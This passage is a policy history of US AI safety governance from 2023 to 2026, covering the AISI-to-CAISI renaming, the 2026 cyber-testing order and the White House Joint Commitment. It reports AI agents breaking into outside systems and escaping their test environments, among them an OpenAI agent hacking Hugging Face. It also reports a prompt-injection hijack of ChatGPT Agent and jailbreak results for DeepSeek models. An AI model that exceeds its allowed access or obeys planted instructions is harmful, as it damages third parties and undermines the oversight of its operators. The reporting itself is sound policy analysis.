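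The Future of Life Institute's grades have hardly changed since the previous edition of its index. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Meta was among the companies with the worst results. By July 2026, Meta had risen from D to D+ and OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their overall grades. The index does not grade the security of model weights separately, and no later scorecard appears to have repeated that part of the 2024 comparison.

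The main news in the 2026 index concerned a different set of promises, which were to pause development if the companies' models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found all four signatories had weakened or dropped these earlier commitments. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause in 2023, so it is not neutral on this question, but the companies' policy changes are a matter of record.

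The 2023 commitments never required a company to pause or to withhold a model, so companies did not break them by dropping these pledges. They had made the pledges in their own safety frameworks, which set out how they would manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published such frameworks after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The frameworks could have supplied the rule for when to stop that the White House text lacked. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria and found much of the wording too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept its word. The scorers of the 2023 promises had the same problem.

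## The order revoked and the institute renamed, 2025 to spring 2026

President Trump revoked the 2023 order within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. The Federal Register lists it among dozens of Biden's actions revoked together. The introduction to the list criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but does not mention AI. Trump gave his reasons three days later in a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and directed his advisers to find anything agencies had done under the 2023 order that hindered that aim.

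### What the revocation ended

The companies' duty to report to the government ended immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The practical loss was limited because the Commerce Department had sent out only one survey and its rule for quarterly reports was still a proposal. Trump also froze pending regulations, which stopped that rule and a second one on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud servers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) noted that little was publicly known about how the reporting had worked.

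The Defense Production Act did not change. Trump's order also did not change agencies' legal powers, so a later administration could in principle send out the same survey again.

NIST's tasks under the order also lapsed. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Inquirer that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". This was true of most of the reports, but the guidelines on red-teaming and misuse were still a draft. NIST could finish them but no longer had a presidential deadline.

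Industry opinion was less hostile to the order than Trump's campaign had been. The investor Marc Andreessen had complained about "onerous regulations" that would hold America back while China went ahead. But Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, who was in Washington for the inauguration, said he strongly agreed with parts of the order and declined to name any harmful part.

Trump's orders left much of the earlier work in place. NIST's finished guidance was voluntary and already public, so companies could keep using it. The institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were separate documents that neither order mentioned. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which had given the institute its formal role in testing, became part of a review of all Biden's security memoranda. The 2023 commitments were the companies' own promises, which Trump had no power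 to revoke.

### Whether the 2023 commitments still apply

Several AI companies said after the November 2024 election that their commitments had not changed. Four months later The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed some of them from its website, including promises to share information about risks and to do research on bias. Anthropic had not announced the change. Hours after TechCrunch reported it, the company replied that it remained committed to the promises and would add a section showing how its work matched them, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. Co-founder Jack Clark also said the company intended to honor them (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025).

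Anthropic still keeps a page on its voluntary commitments. In the July 2026 version, labels under each topic name the commitments that the company's practices support. They include the G7 code of conduct, the Seoul summit safety commitments and a separate White House pledge on sexual images, but not the July 2023 commitments. The page ends with a fuller list, so a missing label does not mean that Anthropic has withdrawn a commitment. The omission does suggest that newer commitments have become more important in how the company describes its obligations.

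It is unclear whether the promises have expired. The companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, and several laws that might qualify had been passed by 2026. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The table compares the eight promises with the California and EU rules.

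| 2023 commitment | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team new models | Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk | Adversarial testing of the most powerful models |
| 2. Share information on risks | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Report serious incidents to regulators |
| 3. Guard unreleased weights | The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models |
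| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | None | None |
| 5. Watermark AI sound and images | Covered by a separate law | Covered, along with text |
| 6. Publish reports on new models | A public report with each new frontier model | Mostly documents for regulators and business customers |
| 7. Research societal risks | None | None |
| 8. Help with society's greatest challenges | None | None |

The promises are better read as still in force, though a company could argue that they have lapsed because these laws cover the serious issues. Three of the eight promises have no counterpart in either place, and the clause does not let them expire one at a time. The laws also cover fewer companies than the promises do. SB 53 applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 order, and places its main duties only on those with annual revenue above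 $500 million. Signatories such as Cohere and Adobe probably fall outside it, so for them nothing has replaced the promise to red-team a new model.

The answer matters less for the largest developers, because they are subject to state law enforceable by fines, unlike their promises to a former president. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is meant to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements, and covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and the protection of model weights. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. So at least one signatory has kept making voluntary promises alongside regulation, though it can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and did so in February 2026.

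### The institute in early 2025

When Trump took office, the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, soon left. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left to run a private standards body, so for a time neither the institute nor its parent agency had a permanent head.

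In February the administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris, the successor to the meeting at Bletchley Park where Raimondo had announced the institute. Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation at the summit, and the United States refused to sign the closing declaration. Britain didn't sign either. Days later Britain's Labour government, which had no quarrel with Biden, renamed its own body the AI Security Institute and said that it would stop working on bias and disinformation. The administration renamed the American institute in June.

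On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 probationary NIST employees, including most of the institute's staff. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy argued that the savings would be trivial, which was correct on the numbers, since the institute's 30 people were less than 1 percent of NIST's workforce.

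The institute then "narrowly" avoided major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, which did not give a figure for any staff losses. The threat alone may have hurt the institute somewhat, since people with rare skills and offers from AI companies have little reason to wait to be dismissed.

Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had also sent members of the institute's consortium a new version of their research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it wanted, along with work on tracing the origin of content and labeling what AI had made. It had added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

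#### Why it survived

The institute stayed open partly because the 2023 order had not created it, so revoking the order did not close it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in the first week that staff would continue their work unless Trump told the Commerce Department otherwise. But the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could have closed the institute with a memo.

Lutnick had several reasons not to close the institute. It could not regulate anyone, so closing it would not have freed companies from any rules. Companies had lobbied to make it permanent. He also liked NIST. At his confirmation hearing, he praised its scientists and said that AI needed a "light-touch" model like the one that had worked in cybersecurity, where the government sets standards and the world follows them. Under a new name, an office that wrote voluntary guidelines would fit this model well.

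Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in January that the institute would get a new name stressing innovation and American leadership, and that other changes would be larger. The first plan was milder than expected. Axios learned that officials planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before.

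### From AISI to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him at an awards ceremony that evening describing the center as a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". The ceremony's organizers reported that Trump was closing the institute, but NIST (2025) described the change as a reform in slides shown to its advisory committee a week later, and the center stayed inside NIST.

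The new mandate is in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The table compares this mandate with the tasks the Department of Commerce (2023) and the White House gave the institute when they announced it.

| Subject | AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines for measuring and improving security; help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
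| Testing models | Lead the government's evaluation of the most advanced models | Lead unclassified tests for national security risks, under voluntary agreements | Kept, with a narrower subject |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Discrimination and privacy | Technical guidance for regulators | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Researchers | Testing environments for them to use | Collaborative research with industry | Narrowed |
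| Partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry's main point of contact in the government | Narrowed |
| Other countries | Align work with similar institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad | Largely reversed |
| Foreign AI systems | Not mentioned | Assess rivals' models, their adoption, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |

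The new mandate includes close work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies. The 2023 announcement did not include this, but the institute already worked with these agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Under the statement, the center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" matters because a tester can show that a model finds a flaw in software, but can hardly demonstrate that a future model will escape human control, the danger that had brought much of the safety community to the subject. The words "such as" leave room for tests for loss of control, and the institute's guidance on misuse had already left that danger out under Biden. But an official who wanted to cut work on it could now cite the mandate.

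#### Continuity or abandonment

In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." He saw the focus on vulnerabilities and model evaluation as a sign that the administration understood that security and innovation go together. Carson's group had spent months lobbying to preserve the institute, so it had reason to present the outcome as a success.

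Others took the name more seriously. MeriTalk ran the headline *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, though its article also reported Lutnick's indication that the center would not abandon safety concerns. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) saw a move from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick had promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, and in the next sentence that the center would hold AI systems to national security standards. Lutnick's complaint about "censorship and regulations" was also an odd description of this office, which had never had the power to censor or regulate.

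Carson was mostly right about the testing of frontier models. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers combined the flaws with a trick that feeds hidden instructions to the model, and could then take over the agent about half the time and control whatever it had access to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The institute had signed its 2024 agreements to do this kind of work, and the UK institute's successor was still testing alongside CAISI.

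The Trump administration also abandoned some of the earlier AI safety work, mainly on present harms, while keeping the testing for catastrophic misuse. In London, Kamala Harris had defined AI safety to include harms such as a patient losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. The June 2025 mandate gave CAISI no reason to look for such cases. Some critics of the safety community had wanted the reverse, with more attention to present harms and less to catastrophe.

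### The Action Plan and the tests of Chinese models

The January order had called for an AI action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it on July 23, 2025. The plan gave CAISI a new presidential assignment, six months after the institute had lost its first. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, look for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems, and test Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's views. Under the plan, agencies including CAISI were also to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, and NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework.

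CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models at the end of September. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The tests covered 19 benchmarks. The main findings were these:

- **Ability:** the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and hacking.
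- **Cost:** one American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- **Jailbreaks:** with a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
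- **Politics:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives.

The hijacking result is the most useful for a company choosing a model, because the company's own data is at risk and the attacker may be anyone who can email the company. The jailbreak result is harder to interpret. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and retrain the model to drop its refusals, so a higher score would have offered little protection against a determined criminal. The same is true of gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had released that August. Still, the gap shows that DeepSeek had put less work into refusals and that an unskilled user would be refused less often.

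The cost comparison depends on prices, which sellers change often, and other firms can host an open model more cheaply than its maker. A larger problem is that the evaluation compared Chinese models only with American ones, so a reader cannot tell whether a weakness is typical of Chinese models, of open models or of models from companies with small safety teams. Including open models from a European company would have helped to separate these explanations. The test of political narratives has a similar gap, since it covered only one government's talking points.

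CAISI also had an interest in the result. Its mandate included promoting American dominance in AI standards, and Lutnick welcomed the evaluation as proof that American AI was far ahead. The numbers may well be right, and several of the gaps are too large to be due to chance. But a government agency that tests the products of its own country's competitors has to publish enough detail for skeptics to check. In 2024, before anyone could accuse it of taking sides, the institute published its methods and scores for American models. Since the name change, most of the long evaluations CAISI has published have been of Chinese models.

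In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST. By then it was also doing more work on measurement itself. NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistics, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyze their results. The wide margins of error in the 2024 hacking tests show why this matters.

NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before federal offices buy it. This could give CAISI some indirect influence, because a company that can ignore its advice may still want the government as a customer. A separate agreement, with the nonprofit OpenMined, covers research. The international network that Raimondo had launched was still meeting, now as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a name that,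 like CAISI's, does not include "safety".

Leadership remained a weak point, and Collin Burns's appointment to run the center in April 2026 fell through within days.

### Attempts to write the body into law

All of this rested on decisions that one official could reverse. Members of Congress had tried to change that before Trump returned to office. Besides the 2024 Senate bill, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a House bill that September to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST. The House Science Committee approved it, but it went no further. The bill's name shows that some of the institute's supporters in Congress were ready to drop the word "safety" months before Lutnick did.

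The later House bill, H.R. 8516, would stop a commerce secretary from closing the office on their own authority, but it would not guarantee the office any money. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting NIST's budget but planned to maintain funding for AI research. In June of that year, Carson asked lawmakers to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". In spring 2026 CAISI still had to ask a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

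## A second order and a second set of company promises, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (the 2026 order) on June 2, 2026. It kept government testing of AI models voluntary but gave the most sensitive part of the work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. In September, six technology executives signed new safety promises at the White House. The order does not mention CAISI, and none of the four steps in the promises involves it.

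### What the 2026 order says

Two months before the order, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company at first gave it only to selected organizations so they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The order seems intended to make this kind of staged release a standing arrangement with the government.

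The order's full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to build a testing process and a framework for using it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline at August 1.

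The testing process is a set of classified benchmarks that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The departments also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer would be able to:

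1. ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, not the public release. Suppose a developer plans to release a covered model to some banks and utilities on September 1 and to everyone else on November 1. The government could have the model from August 2, 30 days before the partners and 91 days before the public. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days before release. If the draft meant public release, the change from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks, at least for developers with a long partner stage.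 The order doesn't say when the 30 days would end for a developer that releases straight to the public.

All of this is optional for the companies, whereas the 2023 order required developers to answer questions. The new order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

The 2026 order is based on tests of the dangerous ability itself, while the 2023 order used computing power as a stand-in for it. That is an improvement, but the government can test a model only after it is built, and if the threshold is secret, a developer can't work out alone whether its model is covered. The order also applies only to hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

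The order gives CAISI a very small part. The three departments must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, and may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". NIST could pass the work to CAISI, which had years of experience with this kind of test, but the order doesn't require it to. By contrast, Biden's October 2024 memorandum had put the same office at the center of the government's testing.

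The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which companies and the government would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Coordination is useful if many organizations are scanning the same programs with similar models, because they would otherwise find the same flaws and overwhelm the people who repair them. The order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

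### The NSA's role and the case for secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check by anyone with the expertise to catch a mistake. It also criticizes the lack of criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital network or a power company can't tell whether it is eligible for early access.

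The order is a little less clear than this objection suggests. Three departments build the tests together, and the sentence that gives the NSA's director the final word refers only to "such a determination", which could mean the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. The objection mostly stands on any of these readings, because the order gives no outsider a role in checking the result. IAPS, the think tank that had commented on the reporting rule in 2024, also noted that the order does not say which factors will decide whether a model is covered or how much of this the public will learn.

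Missing a dangerous model is worse than wrongly designating a harmless one. A developer can refuse the request that follows a wrong designation, but if the NSA misses a dangerous model, the government may not ask for early access and the hospitals may not get their head start.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's national security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

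The Federation acknowledges that this would add time, but the bigger weakness is that the centers are independent of the developers and much less so of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the centers and already has contracts with them. They might catch technical errors, but they are not in a good position to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong.

The order doesn't explain why the tests are classified, though there are some good reasons. A realistic hacking test may include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or techniques that the NSA uses. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, which is why the UK institute kept most of its hacking challenges private in 2024. A developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

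These arguments support hiding the questions and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker for hiding the results, the general subjects of the tests or the criteria for trusted partners. In 2024 the UK institute published its methods and the scores from its hacking tests without revealing its private challenges, so partial disclosure is possible.

### The White House and CAISI in June

On June 9, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal published a story headlined *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Republican senator Ted Budd raised the story on June 26 in a letter to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) referred to reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models.

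Budd agreed with much of the administration's position. He called the NSA's expertise critical and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or attack it with malicious instructions and poisoned data. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and noted that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models through its work on DeepSeek. He asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together and to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

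In the letter, Budd also interpreted the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If he was right, the director controls both the standard and who learns the results.

CAISI continued to publish, or stopped only briefly. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. CAISI later assessed the model, and NIST lists the assessment among the center's news. CAISI also worked with Scale AI, which signed the 2023 commitments, to make DualChem, a chemistry benchmark with 600 questions, and tested about 30 models on it.

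DualChem is a big improvement on some of the 2024 tests. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error with 600 questions is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 600) ≈ 2 percentage points

With the 40 hacking challenges the institute used in 2024, it would be about 8 points. A ten-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance in the old test but would probably be real in the new one.

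Still, neither publication shows that the Journal was wrong. The administration wanted CAISI to expose weaknesses in Chinese models, so it had little reason to block the GLM-5.2 assessment, and the 2026 order does not cover chemistry. The restriction could have been temporary or could have applied mainly to findings about American models' hacking abilities. A detailed public report on a new American model, like the ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, would be much better evidence that CAISI was free to publish.

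### The August framework and the summer's break-ins

The departments finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Talks about the next steps were already under way. But CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

The order does not obviously require this secrecy. It describes the benchmarks as classified, but not the framework, which is an offer to AI developers. A company that took part in the talks presumably knew what it was being offered, but outsiders could not tell how long the government wanted access for in practice, what it would do with the results, or whether any company had signed up.

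The order was designed to address people who use AI to hack, but by then the main worry had changed. Over the summer, AI developers disclosed that their own agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken into other organizations' systems. In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as the incident that set off the new push for safety. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

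On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the hack. A class-action lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that the breach violated California's computer fraud law. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argued that the agent's autonomy was no defense.

The 2026 order would have done little to prevent these break-ins. It lets the government examine a model shortly before trusted partners receive it, but the agents escaped during the companies' own tests. The 2023 testing commitments had a similar gap because they covered only public releases.

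### The 2026 Joint Commitment

The *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* (the 2026 Joint Commitment) came out of a White House lunch on September 29. The signatories were Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Every company except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the original seven companies, attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

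The document is one page long. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and then sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't hack or enter systems "in unintended ways";
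2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first step fills that gap because it covers training, which happens before any release. Its line about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's break-ins. The step is also the first White House promise to mention a model's alignment.

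The third step is weaker than it sounds because an auditor only has to check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. Suppose a company's only control on a testing environment is a weekly check that it has no internet connection. If staff make the check every Monday, the control is working as intended, even though an agent that gets out on a Tuesday could go unnoticed for six days. A good auditor would point this out, but the promise doesn't require it.

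The 2026 Joint Commitment also doesn't require a company to delay a model after a bad report. The internal team must see that the company fixes problems, and the board committee oversees this. The day before the signing, OpenAI chose to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though the commitment would have allowed the company to go ahead.

#### "Morally binding"

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Nobody announced a way to enforce it. When asked about problems with the models, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that lawyers had pointed to in 2023. The FTC's power over broken promises applies at least as well here, since it would be fairly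 easy to prove that a company had promised to hire an outside auditor but had not.

The companies left open the possibility of legislation. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," the document states, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). This is weaker than the 2023 language, in which the White House described the promises as a bridge to government action. The politics were also less favorable to legislation. Trump said the same day that he would not support "guardrails" or other limits on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that earlier proposals from a House task force were obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president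 welcomed the preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much they had achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei called the document a start, and Amodei said that how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the document as closer to finished.

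Outside experts were mostly skeptical. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the hacking incidents and questioned putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes companies into unsafe decisions. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more favorable and thought the agreement was intended to balance regulation with room to innovate, including on safety. The Associated Press also noted that the companies already took some of these steps or had promised to. For example, OpenAI's controlling foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, although the committee's members sit on the foundation's board.

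### The two sets of promises compared

The table sets the 2023 commitments beside the 2026 Joint Commitment.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six companies |
| Scope | The concrete promises cover only new models above a certain level | Frontier models, during training and deployment |
| Red-teaming | By staff and outside experts, on five subjects | Not mentioned by name. Companies monitor capabilities and alignment |
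| Security of weights | Limited access, secure storage, a program against insider threats | Not among the four steps |
| Audit | None | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Disclosure | A public report on each significant new model | Reports to the board committee. None to the public among the four steps |
| Enforcement | None, though the FTC might treat a broken promise as deceptive | None announced, and the same possibility with the FTC |
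| Role of the NIST body | It did not exist yet. The text cites NIST's framework as an example of a shared standard | None in the four steps |

The new document is better on verification. An auditor with access to a company's systems could learn much more than Wang and colleagues could from published documents.

But the public may never see what the auditors find. A company could publish a good report and keep a bad one inside the board committee, so outsiders might know less about compliance than they did in 2024, when they could at least see whether a safety report existed. The omission of model weight security is also strange, because models have become much better at hacking since 2023 and a stolen copy would be far more useful to a criminal.

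The 2023 promises still apply because a second voluntary document is not the kind of regulation that would end them. The five companies that signed both should therefore still be protecting their model weights and publishing reports. Microsoft and Amazon remain committed to the earlier list even though they declined the new one. xAI never made the 2023 commitments, so nothing it has promised the White House covers the theft of its models.

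### What has happened since the signing

Trump had said he would name someone within days to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would head it. Stan also lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, among its leaders.

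The Super Intelligence Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Congress has given it no budget or powers. Its stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others, which is much broader than overseeing the 2026 Joint Commitment. With four busy leaders and no staff of its own, it can hardly check whether six companies' controls work.

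The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, over agents that escaped their testing environments, so Ferguson has legal power over two of the companies he is supposed to coordinate with. That could give the promises some force, but it could also make companies more careful about what they put in writing for an auditor, since the FTC might ask to see it. The investigation of METR is awkward for a plan that depends on outside evaluators, because few organizations have as much experience testing frontier models.

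Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a November commentary by a professional auditor, argues that the agreement needs rules for auditors too, partly so that those who do the work properly aren't undercut by those who don't. The worry is reasonable because each company chooses its auditor and presumably pays the bill, and the four steps do not specify how long an audit should take, what access the auditor gets or which qualifications count. If one firm offers three months of testing and another offers two weeks of interviews, both can sign a report saying that the controls operate as intended.

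The signatories agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and set dates the following January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. This is progress, because the 2023 commitments had no deadlines. The order is a bit odd, however, because the companies would hire their auditors before settling the control standards. That could work if the auditors help to write or criticize the standards, but it would work badly if the companies first fixed them in private and the auditors only confirmed that everyone was following them.

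So far the companies have mainly agreed to a timetable. There is no public audit result to judge.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

Trump also signed an executive order on September 29 requiring agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and not to acknowledge the older term. Basu reported that Trump called on Congress to write the new usage into law. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order is the obvious reason, though the center's web page does not give one.

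The name is misleading for anyone who knows the older literature, where superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. The new official usage covers ordinary AI products, including the chatbot that helps people find government services, and the center has not become an office for controlling superhuman machines.

The center's duties have barely changed since June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still limits the center to voluntary agreements with developers and "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, and assigns it to assess foreign systems. Most of the changes replace "AI" with "SI", and the text still refers to the Department of Defense, which the 2026 order calls the Department of War.

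The 2025 mandate already used the word "unclassified," and Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had told the NSA to develop classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities in coordination with the institute. The 2026 order gives such tests to the NSA and its partners without naming the center, so CAISI is assured a role only in the cyber testing that the government is willing to do in the open. The center can coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods, and may contribute to the classified work that way, but its list of duties mentions neither the 2026 order nor the 2026 Joint Commitment.

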